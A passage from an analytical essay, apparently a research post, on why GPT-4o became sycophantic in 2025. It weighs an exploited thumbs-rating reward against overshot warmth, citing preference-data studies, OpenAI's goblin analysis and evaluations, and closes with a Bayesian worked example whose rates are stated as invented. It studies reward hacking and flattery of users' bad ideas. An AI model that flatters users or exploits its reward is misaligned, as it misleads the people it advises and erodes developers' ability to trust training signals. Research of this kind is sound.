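| Growth | more sycophantic than the previous version | rates at several weights of the thumbs signal |
| Control traits | nothing published | growth of wanted traits in the same run |
| Independent judgments | testers' doubts, and a written policy against sycophancy | blind judgments of paired responses, with their reward scores |
| Turning point | nothing published | independent quality scores at saved checkpoints |
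| Changed reward | OpenAI restored the old model | a run without the thumbs signal and otherwise identical |

The rollback replaced the whole model, so it undid every change at once, not just the change to the reward. It shows that something in the update caused the problem, but not that the thumbs signal did.

### Exploited signal or overshot warmth

One reading is that training exploited the new thumbs signal. Users sometimes reward agreement that does them no good, and training on their ratings made the model more agreeable. OpenAI accepts that user feedback can favor more agreeable responses and probably amplified the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an internal review concluded more bluntly that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. The result also contradicted the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. Steven Adler, a former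 OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the Spec has an entire section on avoiding sycophancy.

On the other reading, OpenAI wanted a warmer model and made it too warm. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the update was meant to make the default personality more intuitive and effective, and that desirable qualities such as being supportive can have unintended side effects. Many users liked the result, at least at first.

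The two readings conflict only if "sycophancy" covers everything from a friendly opening line to praise for a terrible plan. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) define a better trait to measure by counting agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Their automatic grader first assesses whether the claim is valid and then classifies the response. It matched the majority human label on 92% of 299 examples.

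With this grader, they examined three public collections of human preferences. The margin below is how often people preferred the more agreeable response, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one:

| Claim by the user | HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | Chatbot Arena (public votes) | Community Alignment (five countries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
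| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, people preferred agreement only weakly, and much of that preference was for agreement with users who were right. This supports the milder reading, since a reward may often favor agreement where it is warranted. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses to their own questions. Agreement had its largest advantage in the table there, when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. Of the three collections, Chatbot Arena is probably the most similar to thumbs ratings in ChatGPT, and OpenAI has said that people increasingly use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. A thumbs signal could therefore be reasonable for factual questions but badly wrong for personal ones, such as whether to cut off one's family.

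It would help to know whether, on the same prompts, the thumbs signal scores warm corrections higher than agreement with a bad idea. If it does, OpenAI could probably have kept the signal at a lower weight and still had its warmer model. If agreement scores higher, a lower weight would only have slowed the problem.

The thumbs signal is unlikely to be the only cause of the sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored was sycophantic too, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained about the last couple of updates. Some pressure toward sycophancy evidently existed before OpenAI added the signal.

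Several changes that are harmless individually could then make flattery spread when combined. Suppose the old mix of rewards gives flattery a reward tilt of −0.3, and two separate changes would each raise it by 0.2. Either change alone leaves the tilt at −0.1, so flattery declines, but both together raise it to +0.1, so flattery spreads. OpenAI tests many adjustments independently before combining them, and each of these had looked beneficial by itself.

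Memory is another possible cause, and it can have an effect without any reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 finished models a profile of the user directly before the user's message, and inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points. In a separate experiment, they trained a small model for 1,000 steps with grading instructions that either emphasized or suppressed values such as supportiveness. The difference was only about 3 points, even though they had picked values likely to cause problems. These experiments are too different to compare directly, but a developer who changes memory and rewards in the same update can't assume that the rewards caused a rise in sycophancy. OpenAI said it had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

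The update's validation of bad ideas was probably an exploit by the standard of OpenAI's own Spec, and user feedback probably contributed. The warmer tone may well have been an intended trait. Neither judgment is based on a measurement of how much the thumbs signal rewarded the behavior.

### What only the developer can check

OpenAI could have made that measurement, and it later did so for a different trait. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Staff took responses generated during reinforcement learning and compared those that used these words with those that didn't, for the same task. The reward that stood out was meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, and it scored responses with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

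This measures the reward tilt directly and is much more informative than counting goblins. It still doesn't quite establish an exploit, because a response with a goblin may also be more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. Replacing the goblin with a duller noun and rescoring the response would separate the goblin's effect on the score from the effect of the other playfulness.

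People outside the company have no access to the reward scores, saved checkpoints or training setup. They can't treat successive releases as doses of one treatment, because the data, prompts and goals change along with the amount of training. Goblins became more common again in GPT-5.5, although that model never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI found many goblins in the example responses used to train it, and explains that responses from earlier models can end up in such data. A chart of goblins by release would show a steady climb, but not the change in how they got into the model.

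Sycophancy, by contrast, fell. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o, and it reports that GPT-5 cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. The drop doesn't show that more optimization cured the problem, because OpenAI had set out to reduce sycophancy.

Even describing how a released model behaves is hard, because results can depend on the interface and the date of the test. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which a simulated user drifted toward delusions or conspiracy theories. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 both in the ordinary chat window and through the API, the interface that programmers use. In the chat window, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behavior, including sycophancy, as GPT-5. Through the API, GPT-4o showed nearly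 twice as much as it had in the chat window, while GPT-5 showed somewhat less. The same API model's behavior also completely reversed between tests two months apart, so an outsider who compared an old API result with a new chat result could find almost any trend.

Guesses about causes are even less reliable. After the rollback began, Willison (2025), who writes a blog about software and language models, compared leaked system prompts from before and after the fix. The old prompt told the model to try to match the user's vibe. OpenAI later confirmed that this phrase was not the cause, though it had looked like an obvious one, and other observers said it had been there much longer. The new prompt was a temporary patch.

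Outsiders can still put a fixed set of questions to a model through the chat window, record the date, and count agreement only when the user's claim doesn't warrant it. They can have people compare paired responses without knowing where they came from. They can also score those pairs with public reward models, as Shapira and colleagues did, to learn what common preference data tends to favor. This work can establish that a habit is widespread and bad for users, but not that OpenAI's reward favored it. For a version that was live for only a few days, it also depends on responses that somebody happened to save.

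Complaints on social media are a weak substitute for paired judgments. The blogger Sean Goedecke pointed out at the time that developers on Twitter are not typical users, and that only OpenAI knew how most people were reacting to the new personality.

Courts and regulators may eventually learn more. In June 2026, a group of state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on user engagement and retention, deep learning models and internal policies, according to Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition* lists model sycophancy among the probe's targets. The most useful documents for this question would be the reward scores for responses that agree with the user and responses that correct the user on the same prompts, and records of any training runs that left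 out users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Combining the evidence

Someone with results from several checks can combine them by multiplying their likelihood ratios. In the earlier example with 1,000 traits, a trait that had grown had a 34% probability of being an exploit, or odds of about 0.51 to 1.

Suppose independent judges find a quality penalty for 70% of exploits and 10% of intended traits. Finding a penalty then multiplies the odds that a trait is an exploit by 0.70/0.10, or 7. Suppose also that removing the trait's reward leaves quality the same or higher for 80% of exploits and 20% of intended traits. That result multiplies the odds by 4.

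| Evidence so far | Odds of an exploit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The trait grew | 0.51 | 34% |
| Judges also found a quality penalty | 3.6 | 78% |
| Quality also held up without the reward | 14.3 | 93% |

The rates are invented, but it is realistic that the two checks that measure quality account for most of the change in the odds. If quality had instead dropped when the trait lost its reward, that conflicting result would have divided the odds by 4 and lowered the probability from 78% to 47%.

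Multiplying the likelihood ratios is valid only if the first result doesn't change the probability of the second, among exploits and among intended traits separately. Two checks that rely on the same judges usually break this condition. The judges wrongly penalized 10% of intended traits, perhaps because they dislike a chatty tone. If they then evaluate the run without the reward for chattiness, they will probably prefer it for the same mistaken reason. Suppose they prefer the run without the reward for 90% of these traits, and for 90% of the exploits they had penalized. The second likelihood ratio is then 0.90/0.90, or 1, and the probability stays at 78%. Multiplying by 4 anyway would count the same judgment twice and wrongly raise the probability to 93%.

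In the GPT-4o case, the new reward signal came from thumbs ratings, which OpenAI's A/B tests also look at, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The test results would have looked good whether the update had improved the model or exploited users' taste for flattery. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, so the good A/B results were hardly any evidence against an exploit. The increase in daily use adds little evidence, because flattery could plausibly bring people back too.

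The evidence against the update overlaps too. The testers, public critics and internal reviewers were different people, but the review followed the outcry, and many of the complaints may have been about the same overbearing tone. It is safer to count them as one finding of a quality penalty. The growth in sycophancy prompted the investigation, so it shouldn't count separately either, and the starting point is the original 30%. With the same invented rates, one quality penalty raises that to 75%. Even this gives generous weight to the testers' judgments, since they knew they were trying a new model and were not comparing matched responses. Justifying a figure much above 75% would require a training run without the thumbs signal, evaluated by people who had no part in the first round of judgments.
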